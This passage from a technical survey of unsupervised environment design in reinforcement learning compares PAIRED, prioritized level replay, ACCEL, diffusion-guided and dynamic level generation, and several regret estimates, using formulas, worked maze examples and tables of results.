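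The maze results supported PAIRED in 2020, but they come from few runs, and 18% is only nine successes in 50 attempts. Later comparisons were much less favourable. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that domain randomization solved a Labyrinth test maze in 51% of attempts and averaged 76% over eight test mazes, and that PAIRED did about as well. *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that PAIRED's average success rate on 12 test mazes was 8% lower than domain randomization's. Training lengths and software differ between these studies, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2020 ones, but the original PAIRED no longer has a clear advantage over random mazes.

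### How the training goes wrong

The locked-door problem occurs in practice. Mead and colleagues trained PAIRED on mazes that could contain a key and a locked door, then tested the protagonist on mazes where it had to use the key, and it did extremely poorly. They argue that this happened because the antagonist had trained on the same levels as the protagonist, so it was no better at using keys and the adversary had little to gain from building mazes that required them.

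This weakness also matters for goal misgeneralization. If both agents have learned to run to the top-left corner, both fail when the cheese is somewhere else. The estimated regret is zero on the mazes that would correct the protagonist, even though its true regret there is large. PAIRED can overcome this only if the antagonist happens to reach the cheese often enough to create a gap between the two agents' returns.

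The opposite problem is an antagonist that gets ahead on levels that happen to suit it. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found this in a car-racing game where the adversary shaped the track by placing 12 points. The protagonist fell behind on early tracks and never caught up. After 2 million training steps, the tracks became much simpler. The antagonist kept doing well on them, but after 5 million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive around a track, even though both agents used the same learning algorithm and trained on the same tracks. Because the adversary kept earning reward for easy tracks, it had no incentive to build anything else.

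The adversary's learning problem is also hard. It makes dozens of choices before it receives a single reward, which doesn't show which blocks mattered. Some blocks may be in places that neither agent visits, but the choices to put them there still get credit or blame. Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that went through all 169 squares in order and decided what to put in each. Agents trained with it solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the version the researchers adopted. They suspected that the untrained adversary mostly built impossible mazes, which taught the agents nothing and produced no regret to train the adversary.

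The adversary's task also keeps changing, because both agents change while it learns. It may need many gradient updates to get better at building a certain kind of maze, and by then the protagonist may have mastered that kind. Mediratta and colleagues found that the adversary often settled on a narrow set of designs before training was over. Chung and colleagues mapped the mazes PAIRED generated and likewise found that they ended up in one small region of the level space. Training on such a narrow set does little to prepare the protagonist for other levels.

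### Changing the benchmark and the incentives

Gur and colleagues used PAIRED to train agents to fill in forms and navigate websites. Their adversary assembled sites from 40 components, such as text fields, menus and shopping carts. To avoid depending on one antagonist, they let whichever agent did better on a site serve as the antagonist:

estimated regret = max(R₁, R₂) − ½(R₁ + R₂) = ½|R₁ − R₂|

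Here R₁ and R₂ are the two agents' returns. Whenever the returns differ, the estimate is positive and the weaker agent has a higher return to match. But the estimate is still zero when both agents fail equally, so Gur and colleagues added a budget that pushed the adversary to use fewer components when the better agent's return was low and more when that return was high.

The original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting. With the flexible antagonist and the budget, agents completed more than 80% of tasks on unseen test sites at the easiest of four difficulty levels. The budget helps agents get started, but it depends on the number of components being a fair measure of difficulty. The flexible antagonist doesn't always help either. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, it did worse than the fixed antagonist, though still better than domain randomization. They attributed this to the adversary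 being unable to coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing.

Mediratta and colleagues tested two other changes. The first gave both the adversary and the agents an entropy bonus, which rewards a network for keeping its action probabilities spread out. This discourages the adversary from settling on a few designs. The second was behaviour cloning, in which the protagonist also learns to imitate the antagonist's actions. In the two-way version, each agent imitates the other. The table gives the average return on 20 racetracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits, and the share of successful attempts on 12 test mazes after training on mazes with either 25 blocks or 0 to 60 blocks.

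| Method | Racing | 25 blocks | 0–60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| With two-way cloning | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| With entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| With entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Robust PLR or ACCEL | 531 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The last row covers methods without a trained adversary. Robust PLR generates levels at random and trains on those with high estimated regret, while ACCEL also randomly edits such levels. The first two figures are for Robust PLR and the third is for ACCEL.

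Every version with the entropy bonus beat the original PAIRED in all three settings, which suggests that the narrow range of levels was a large part of the problem. Cloning without the bonus helped in racing, where the protagonist had fallen behind, but often hurt in the mazes. The best combination differed by setting, so a designer would have to try several. Cloning also makes the two agents more alike, and if the antagonist has learned a wrong goal, the protagonist will copy it.

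*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) changes the adversary's incentive more radically. Its level builder receives the agent's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels and earns reward when those scores improve, with a penalty for uneven progress. The scores give the builder direct information about the agent as it changes, but the builder no longer searches for high regret and can miss weaknesses that the evaluation levels don't reveal.

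### Steering a diffusion model with regret

Chung and colleagues' method, ADD, builds levels with a diffusion model instead of training a level builder by reinforcement learning. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps to produce a sample. They trained the model once, on 10 million random mazes, and then left it unchanged.

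ADD's objective adds an entropy term to regret, which rewards the adversary for variety as well as difficulty. The ideal adversary chooses each level with probability proportional to exp(regret/ω), where ω is the weight on entropy. With ω at 0.2, the frontier maze in the earlier table would be about 16 times as likely as the easy one, whereas an adversary that only maximized regret would never build the easy one.

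To steer the diffusion model, a second network predicts the range of returns that the current policy would get on a given maze. Chung and colleagues estimate regret from these predictions and compute the estimate's gradient, which shows how to change the maze to increase the estimate. Each noise-removal step moves the maze slightly in that direction. The level builder therefore gets detailed guidance on the whole maze instead of a single number at the end.

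ADD agents solved 85% of attempts on 12 test mazes, compared with 72% for ACCEL. Without regret guidance, ADD solved 63%, about the same as domain randomization, so the diffusion model alone doesn't explain the gain. Every method had the same number of environment steps, which put ACCEL at a disadvantage because it uses some of its steps to score levels without updating the policy. With half the steps, and so about as many policy updates as ACCEL, ADD also solved 72%. ADD's advantage in the mazes is therefore that it needs fewer environment steps, which is useful when simulation is slow.

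ADD also got the highest return on all six test terrains for a simulated two-legged walker. Here its training levels became easier over time because most random terrains were too difficult for the agent to learn from.

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that ADD is not guaranteed to reach its ideal distribution of levels, and that they have no tight bound on the error in its regret estimate. The network that predicts returns also lags behind the agent, because it learns from episodes played before the latest policy update.

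### Building the level while the agent explores it

Mead and colleagues kept an adversary trained by reinforcement learning but made its reward less sparse. Their method, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), begins each episode with an empty level. Whenever new squares come into the agent's 5-by-5 view, the adversary chooses their contents before the agent moves again. The adversary never builds parts of the maze that the agent doesn't see, so those parts can't add noise to its reward.

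DEGen has no antagonist. It uses a regret estimate called MNA, which is an average of one term for each of the agent's steps:

estimated regret = (1/T) · (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T)

T is the number of steps in the episode and G_t is the term for step *t*. An adversary that builds the whole maze first can receive this average only at the end. In DEGen, the adversary gets feedback on each choice much sooner, because each action is rewarded using the terms for the steps that the agent takes before the adversary acts again. For example, if the agent walks five steps after the adversary fills a square, the reward for filling that square is the sum of those five terms divided by T.

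In ordinary mazes, DEGen agents succeeded in 96% of attempts on eight test levels, compared with 34% for agents trained by an adversary that used the same regret estimate but built the full maze first. The next table shows the results for mazes where the agent had to fetch a key. All three methods used the same regret estimate, and the test mazes stayed the same while the training mazes grew.

| Size of training mazes | DEGen | PLR | ACCEL |
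|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 17 × 17 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 21 × 21 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

In a larger random maze, the door is less likely to block the only route to the goal, so PLR and ACCEL find fewer mazes that require the key. A trained adversary can learn to build them. But DEGen's lead over PLR doesn't grow steadily with maze size, since the two are almost level at 17 × 17. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, agents trained with DEGen succeeded in 49% of attempts, compared with 51% for the best version of ACCEL.

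DEGen took about 26 hours per training run, compared with roughly seven for PLR and six for ACCEL. Mead and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of policy updates, so the results don't show what PLR or ACCEL would achieve with the same computing time. They recommend the faster methods for small environments, where performance is similar.

An adversary that builds the maze during play can also wait until the mouse turns and then put the cheese in the other direction, which it can't do if it has to finish the maze first. PAIRED's equilibrium theorem doesn't cover this, and Mead and colleagues offer no theorem of their own. DEGen also requires knowing exactly which parts of a level the agent is about to see. That is simple on a grid but much harder in a 3D game or for a robot with a camera. Mead and colleagues suggest that a learned model of the environment might eventually generate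 the agent's observations directly.

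## Selecting and editing levels instead of building them

A trained adversary adapts slowly because it needs many updates to change what it builds. A simpler approach is to generate levels at random, estimate how much the agent could learn from each one, and replay the most useful ones. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced this method, known as PLR. Later versions changed which levels the agent trains on and added small random edits to the stored levels.

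### How prioritized level replay works

Before each episode, PLR randomly selects either a new level or one the agent has already played. After the episode, it records when the level was played and scores the level by estimating how much the agent would learn from playing it again. The original score was the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its own return. Later versions use estimates of regret.

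The chance of replaying level *i* combines its score with its staleness, meaning how long ago the agent last played it:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i)

P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the highest-scoring level has rank 1, so a smaller β concentrates replay on the top levels. P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between P_score and P_stale.

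The table shows an example with three stored levels. Both β and ρ are 0.3, as in several of the maze experiments.

| Level | Rank | Episodes since last played | P_score | P_stale | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| C | 3 | 70 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Level C has a lower score than B but a higher chance of replay, because its score is older. A score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level, and the agent may since have mastered that level or forgotten how to solve it. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both scores and staleness.

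When the supply of levels is unlimited, PLR keeps a fixed number of them in a level buffer. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), describes the replacement rule. Once the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest chance of replay, but only if the new level has a higher score. The buffer must be large enough. In one of Jiang's maze tasks, PLR with a buffer of 500 levels was the only version that failed to beat uniform sampling.

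Selection can give rare levels far more weight than they have in an average. Suppose again that the generator puts the cheese outside the top-left corner in one maze in 1,000. If one such maze has the top score in a buffer of 4,000 levels, the settings above give it about 87% of the score-based draws and 61% of all replays. Its share falls once the mouse learns to solve it. Selection only has this effect if the maze gets a high score, which depends on how well the score reflects regret.

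Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels per game and then played unseen ones. PLR raised the average test return by 28% over uniform sampling, and the gains were statistically significant in 10 games. In a separate maze task, PLR did better with 6,000 training levels than uniform sampling did with all of the roughly 4 billion available. PLR made little progress in ordering the levels for about 4,000 updates, then gradually moved towards harder ones, although it had no information about their difficulty.

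*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses PLR's replay formula to draw levels from its buffer. *PACE* (2026) also keeps a buffer but scores each level by how much a trial update on it changes the policy's parameters.

### Training only on replayed levels

The original PLR trains the agent on every level it plays, including the new random ones. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and others proposed a version that trains only on replayed levels, known as robust PLR. Each round takes one of two forms:

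- **Replay:** the agent plays a level from the buffer, the algorithm updates the policy, and the level gets a new score.
- **Search:** the agent plays a new random level without any policy update, and the level enters the buffer if its score is high enough.

The replay rate is the probability that a round is a replay. At a replay rate of 0.5, robust PLR uses about half of its episodes only for scoring. The researchers had a theoretical reason for not training on these episodes.

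They modelled training as a game between an agent and two sources of levels. A regret-maximizing adversary supplies a share *p* of the training levels, and a random generator supplies the rest. Here *p* always means the adversary's share of the levels that update the policy. It is not the replay rate. The agent tries to maximize its average return over the whole mixture. If all returns lie between B₋ and B₊, then in a Nash equilibrium

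worst-case regret ≤ R* + 2(B₊ − B₋)(1 − p)

where R* is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. The researchers derived this bound from a more general theorem about games with two sources of levels, which they call dual curriculum games.

The proof compares the agent's policy with a minimax regret policy. In equilibrium, no policy has a higher average return than the agent's on the full mixture. The random generator supplies a share 1 − *p* of that mixture, so replacing its levels with the adversary's changes any policy's average return by at most (B₊ − B₋)(1 − *p*). This change can affect both policies, so on the adversary's levels the minimax regret policy can outperform the agent's by at most 2(B₊ − B₋)(1 − *p*). Because the adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds R* by at most the same amount.

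Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. With *p* at 0.5 or below, the bound is at least R* + 1, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed 1. With *p* at 0.9, the agent's worst-case regret is at most 0.2 above the minimum. With *p* at 1, the agent's policy is exactly minimax regret. Robust PLR is designed for this last case at any replay rate, because it never updates the policy on random levels.

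A lower *p* can do harm, as an example adapted from the proof shows. The level space contains maze A, maze B and thousands of other mazes, and there are four basic policies.

| Policy | Maze A | Maze B | Any other maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B specialist | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A generalist | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B generalist | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The minimax regret policy chooses between the two specialists with equal probability, which gives it a worst-case regret of 0.5. Now let *p* be 0.5, so that half the levels come from the adversary, and suppose the adversary chooses mazes A and B equally often. Each specialist averages 0.5 on the adversary's levels and almost 0 on the random ones, or about 0.25 overall. Each generalist averages about 0.3 on both kinds of level, so the agent prefers the generalists. If it chooses between them with equal probability, its expected return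 in maze A or B is 0.3 and its regret there is 0.7. Neither the agent nor the adversary can gain by changing its strategy, so training can settle on a policy whose worst-case regret is 0.2 higher than necessary. When *p* is 1, the specialists average 0.5 and the generalists 0.3, so the agent returns to the minimax regret policy.

Like PAIRED's guarantee, this result describes an equilibrium that training may never reach. It also assumes that the adversary has access to the true regret and can choose any level. Robust PLR only estimates its scores and can replay only the levels in its buffer. With ρ set to 0.3, it also chooses about 30% of its replays by staleness instead of score.

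### Replay in mazes and on racetracks

The same framework led to REPAIRED, which combines replay with PAIRED. PAIRED's adversary replaces the random generator, and the protagonist and antagonist each have their own level buffer. The method uses episodes on new levels to score those levels and train the adversary, but it trains the two agents only on replayed levels. Both sources of levels are designed to maximize regret, so the equilibrium policy in the idealized game is minimax regret regardless of the share each source supplies.

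The researchers trained agents on mazes with up to 25 blocks and on randomly generated racetracks. The table gives the average success rate on eight test mazes and the average return on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, over ten training runs.

| Method | Mazes | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

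In racing, robust PLR clearly beat the original PLR despite making half as many policy updates. In the mazes, its lead was statistically significant only when both methods made the same number of updates, which raised robust PLR's success rate to 0.7. Adding replay to PAIRED, which produces REPAIRED, helped considerably, but REPAIRED still did worse in racing than training on random tracks. So in these tests, a random generator was a better source of levels than a trained adversary.

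In the mazes, selection helped most when the generator rarely produced useful levels. With up to 50 blocks, random mazes had more structure, and after 500 million steps domain randomization and all the replay methods solved almost every test maze.

### Editing the levels worth keeping

PLR can find a useful maze but can't modify it to make new ones. Each new maze is an independent draw from the generator, and fewer of these draws challenge the agent as it improves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) addressed this with ACCEL. ACCEL works like robust PLR, but it also makes a slightly altered copy of a stored level after the agent trains on it. The agent plays the copy without updating its policy, and ACCEL adds the copy to the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.

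In the maze experiments, ACCEL made five random edits to each copied level. An edit could add a block, remove one or move the goal. The method relies on the assumption that small edits usually change regret only slightly. If so, edited copies of a high-regret level are better candidates than new random levels.

This can build a difficult maze from an empty room where the mouse and cheese are in the same row, eight steps apart. An untrained mouse often misses the cheese, so the room enters the buffer. The mouse then learns to run straight to the cheese. In one edited copy, a new block happens to land on the direct route, making the shortest path ten steps. The mouse runs into the block and gets stuck, so this copy also enters the buffer.

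Several generations later, edits have extended the obstacle into a wall three squares long, centred on the mouse's row, and the shortest path is twelve steps. The mouse now solves the empty room every time, so that room's score falls and a higher-scoring level replaces it. Another edit seals off the cheese, which leaves a maze with zero regret that ACCEL would discard if its score were accurate. Other edits to the walled maze move the cheese or open a new route, and some of the resulting levels become starting points for the next generation.

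Parker-Holder and colleagues traced one maze through 63 generations, testing four versions of the agent saved at different points in training. At generation 27, all four could solve the maze, and the score was highest for the earliest agent, saved after 5,000 updates. By generation 63, only the agents saved after 15,000 and 20,000 updates got a high return. The maze had become harder as the agent improved, although the algorithm was given no definition of what makes a maze hard.

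Editing also produces variety among similar levels. Three descendants of one maze looked similar from the starting square, but the agent had to go in different directions to reach the goal. Memorizing the route through one maze would fail in another, so the agent had to explore.

### What editing added

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL on mazes and on a simulated two-legged walker whose terrain could include stumps, stairs, gaps and rough ground. ACCEL edited the terrain by changing the size or number of these obstacles. The table gives the average success rate on 12 test mazes and the average return on six test terrains.

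| Method | Mazes | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.62 | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 0.71 | 103 |
| ACCEL, ordinary random start | 0.88 | 141 |
| ACCEL, easy start | 0.90 | 203 |

The easy start means empty rooms in the mazes and very small obstacles for the walker. Starting easy made little difference in the mazes, where editing accounted for nearly all the gain over robust PLR. For the walker, it mattered more than editing. Much of the random terrain was too hard to learn from, and an agent that keeps falling may learn to stand still instead of walking.

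The agents also attempted random mazes of 51 by 51 squares, compared with 15 by 15 in training (both sizes include the outer walls). ACCEL agents solved 53% and robust PLR agents 25%, while agents trained with the other methods failed. Successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that works in mazes where all the walls connect. On mazes of 101 by 101 squares, ACCEL agents solved about 8%.

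ACCEL also scores more levels than robust PLR, so the researchers checked whether this explained its advantage by replacing the edited copies with the same number of extra random mazes. After 10,000 updates, the success rate was 58% with the extra random mazes and 79% with random edits. The researchers also trained a network to choose edits that raised the score, and agents trained with it had a success rate of 74%. Random edits did at least as well as learned ones and were simpler to use.

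Each method in these comparisons received the same number of policy updates. Robust PLR and ACCEL play extra episodes to score levels, so they used at least twice as many simulation steps as domain randomization. A fair test of efficiency has to include those steps.

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. It includes a control that trains on random terrain at a tenth of full difficulty, with no selection or editing. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the robots. "Mild" is random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and "new" is structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no method trained on.

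| Method | Go1, mild | Go1, new | Barkour, mild | Barkour, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Easy random terrain | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |

On mild terrain, both robots did better after training on easy random terrain than after training with ACCEL. So much of ACCEL's advantage over domain randomization there could come from its easy start. On new terrain, all five robots had a higher average success rate after training with ACCEL than after training on easy random terrain, though for one the difference was only about two percentage points. Selection and editing seem to help more when the test differs from training. No method was best everywhere, and a standard robotics curriculum that raises the difficulty whenever the robot succeeds was among the best slightly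 more often than ACCEL.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what the designer must supply and in how many episodes they play for each episode that trains the agent. The figures in the table use the replay rates from the maze experiments, which were 0.5 for robust PLR and REPAIRED and 0.8 for ACCEL.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Episodes per training episode | Levels it can miss |
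|---|---|---|---|
| PLR | A generator that can reproduce its levels | 1 | Those the generator never produces |
| Robust PLR | The same | 2 | Those the generator never produces |
| ACCEL | A generator and a way to edit levels | 2.25 | Those that edits cannot reach |
| REPAIRED | A trainable level builder and a second agent | 2 for each agent | Those the builder has not learned to make |

In ten rounds, ACCEL typically plays eight stored levels for training, eight edited copies for scoring and two new levels for scoring. Only eight of these 18 episodes train the agent, so ACCEL plays 2.25 episodes for each training episode. For the same number of policy updates in the mazes, ACCEL used 369 million simulation steps and robust PLR used 327 million, which fits this estimate.

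Training a second agent and a level builder takes even longer. On the hardware used for *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, 250 million steps in the mazes took about 40 hours with domain randomization, 100 hours with either version of PLR, and 160 hours with PAIRED or REPAIRED.

PLR is the easiest method to add to an existing simulator. It needs only an identifier for each level, such as the random seed that produced it, and a way to reset the simulator to that level. ACCEL needs access to the contents of a level to edit it, because changing a seed slightly usually produces an unrelated level.

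Selection can't find levels that the generator never produces. In the CoinRun experiment, the coin was at the far right of every training level, so no ranking of those levels could have shown the agent a coin anywhere else. Extremely rare levels are almost as hard to find, since the system may never draw one during training. This problem grows with the size of the level space, because interesting combinations of features become less likely to appear by chance.

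ACCEL can reach levels that its generator would almost never produce, but the available edits limit which ones. If the edits move walls but not the cheese, every descendant of a maze with the cheese in the corner also has it there. Adding keys and doors would require a new kind of edit. A level can also be out of reach in practice if every sequence of edits that leads to it passes through low-scoring levels, because ACCEL discards those levels before editing them further.

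Editing can also narrow the search. In a small grid world with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a buffer of 4,000 levels that received no new levels from the generator with a buffer of 10,000 that did. In the smaller buffer, a larger share of the highest-scoring levels came from just ten original ones, and the agent did worse on test levels. Buffer size and the supply of new levels both differed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers expected larger level spaces to need a method that actively encourages variety.

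## Estimating regret when the best possible return is unknown

An adversary can calculate regret only if it knows the best return any policy could get on the level. In the mouse's maze, a standard search algorithm can find the shortest path to the cheese, and the best return follows from its length. Most environments have no such easy way to find the best return. On a racetrack, a designer would have to train an agent on that one track until it stopped improving, and even then a better policy might exist. An adversary that compares thousands of levels can't do this for each of them.

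PAIRED uses its antagonist's return in place of the best possible return. PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own episodes. Most of these estimates rely on the critic's prediction of future return in state *s*, written V(s).

### Five stand-ins for regret

The original PLR scored levels by the average size of the critic's errors. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* warned that this score can favour policies with highly variable returns, and proposed two estimates of regret to replace it. The first is positive value loss:

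δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

positive value loss = the average over the episode of max(A_t, 0)

δ_t measures how much better a step turned out than the critic predicted. A_t adds up these differences over the rest of the episode, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later ones lose weight. The score ignores negative values of A_t. It assumes that returns above the critic's prediction show how well the agent could do, so the estimate depends on how the agent currently behaves. Suppose the mouse always takes a 40-step route to cheese that is ten steps away. With γ at 0.99, its regret is about 0.24, but the score is zero because the critic accurately predicts the return from the longer route.

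The second estimate, maximum Monte Carlo or MaxMC, uses the highest return that the agent has ever had on the level:

MaxMC = the average over the episode of R_max − V(s_t)

If the mouse has taken the ten-step route even once, MaxMC stays positive until the critic predicts that result every time. MaxMC underestimates regret if the agent has never come close to the best return, and any error in the critic's prediction directly affects the score. Mead and colleagues point out that it also suits only tasks where the reward comes at the end, because R_max counts the reward for the whole episode while V(s_t) counts only the reward still to come.

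Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, dropped the critic and scored levels by learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p)

The learnability score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level. Rutherford and colleagues interpret *p* as the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − *p* as the room left for improvement. The score is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves the level half the time. Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues had derived the same score in 2023 for two simple learning settings, where choosing the level with the highest score gives the largest expected improvement at each step. Estimating *p* takes several attempts per level, and the formula applies only to deterministic tasks that end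 in success or failure. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) uses the variance interpretation to extend the score to other deterministic tasks.

Mead and colleagues returned to the critic with MNA, or maximised negative advantage. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the mouse's starting square and 0.8 at a junction further on. The mouse reaches the junction, takes the wrong turn and never finds the cheese. In a deterministic maze, another policy could repeat the moves to the junction and then act as the mouse usually does from there. Ignoring discounting, the best return from the start is therefore at least 0.8, and the mouse's regret is at least 0.5, provided that the critic is accurate. For a step *t* and a horizon of *n* steps, the formula is

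B_k = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1}r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k})

G_t = max(B_0, B_1, …, B_n) − B_n

B_k combines the rewards from the next *k* steps with the critic's prediction for the state that follows them. Subtracting B_n instead of V(s_t) makes the estimate depend more on observed rewards and less on the critic, but also makes it noisier. MNA averages G_t over several horizons and then over all the steps in the episode. Mead and colleagues also set the score to zero on any level the agent has never solved, because a critic can overestimate the return in a maze whose cheese is sealed off.

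Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, added a term to positive value loss:

estimated regret = positive value loss + α · (average prediction error)

The prediction error comes from a separate network that learns to predict the agent's next observation, and α sets its weight. Cho and colleagues split the regret of a single action into the critic's error, the immediate reward lost and a gap in future value. They argue that positive value loss captures only the critic's error, and that the gap in future value depends partly on how well a learned model predicts the environment. TRACED also favours levels with high "co-learnability", meaning that the estimated regret of the levels the agent replayed next tended to fall after it trained on them.

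### Four levels under each score

Suppose success returns 1 and failure returns 0, with no discounting. The agent always solves the first level and solves the second half the time. It never solves the third, although another policy could, and no policy can solve the fourth. For simplicity, let λ be 1, let the critic's prediction equal the agent's success rate throughout, and let the last step decide the outcome. The table gives the average score over many episodes, and *e* is the prediction error, which varies by level.

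| Score | Mastered | Half-solved | Solvable, never solved | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| MNA | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| TRACED's regret estimate | α*e* | 0.25 + α*e* | α*e* | α*e* |

The third level has the highest possible regret, but MaxMC and learnability both give it zero. MaxMC is zero because the best return so far is 0 and the critic correctly predicts 0, and learnability is zero because *p* is 0. The adversary sees only failures on both the third and fourth levels, so it can't tell them apart. TRACED can separate them only if their prediction errors differ, and an unsolvable level may well be the harder one to predict.

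*Frontier Learning* (2026) uses the same gap for language models. It defines a model's regret on a problem as its best score minus its success rate, where the best score is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. This gives the same four numbers as MaxMC.

Scoring levels the agent has never solved as zero is deliberate, because an adversary that treated them as solvable would fill the training set with impossible levels. This does little harm when the generator makes many impossible levels and the agent eventually learns to solve hard levels by practising on easier ones. It does more harm when the agent fails consistently for a reason that its other training doesn't correct, such as always heading for the wrong corner.

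An inaccurate critic also distorts MaxMC. If it predicts a return of only 0.6 on a level the agent always solves, MaxMC is 0.4, nearly as high as on the half-solved level. If it predicts 0.3 on a level the agent never solves, MaxMC is −0.3. A critic whose predictions vary too little between levels will therefore make easy levels look more useful than hard ones.

### What the older scores track in practice

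Rutherford and colleagues tested the two older scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot uses laser range readings to drive to a goal. Each map is 11 metres square, and obstacles fill up to 60% of it. They ran the best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. The agent then played each level again in ten parallel runs of 512 steps, and they compared the average scores with the agent's success rates.

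MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly positively with success rate. On solvable levels in a success-or-failure task, regret falls as the success rate rises, so a good estimate of regret would have correlated negatively with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspected that the critic's value estimates were inaccurate, because the robot sees little of the map and the value of its position is hard to judge.

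They also examined what ended up in the level buffers during training. Averages over three runs appear below.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
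| Random levels | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Random levels with the highest learnability | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The levels in the buffers had about the same average learnability as random levels, even though the buffers were meant to hold the levels where the agent had most to learn. Even the 50 levels with the highest scores had low learnability. The last two rows come from agents trained with a different method, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap between 0.22 and 0.02 is too large for that to matter much.

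### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues developed a different method, sampling for learnability (SFL). At regular intervals, the current agent plays a large batch of random levels without updating its policy. SFL scores each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level, and keeps the highest-scoring levels in a buffer. Until the next batch is tested, the agent trains on levels drawn uniformly from the buffer, sometimes mixed with new random ones. In JaxNav, SFL tested 5,000 levels every 50 updates, kept the best 100 and trained only on those. In the grid mazes, it tested 25,000 levels every 100 updates, kept 1,000, and drew half of the training levels from outside the buffer.

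The extra episodes took little time, because the simulators run thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor and the algorithm calculates no gradients for them. A training run in single-robot JaxNav took about 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with domain randomization and 84 with robust PLR. With a slow simulator or a real robot, the extra episodes could take longer than the training.

Rutherford and colleagues also changed how they tested agents. Hand-designed test mazes are an arbitrary sample, and an average over them says little about the worst case. Their procedure has four steps:

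1. Generate 10,000 random levels and keep only solvable ones in the set.
2. Let the agent play each level ten times.
3. Find the α% of levels where its success rate is lowest.
4. Let the agent play those levels again, and report its average success rate on the new attempts.

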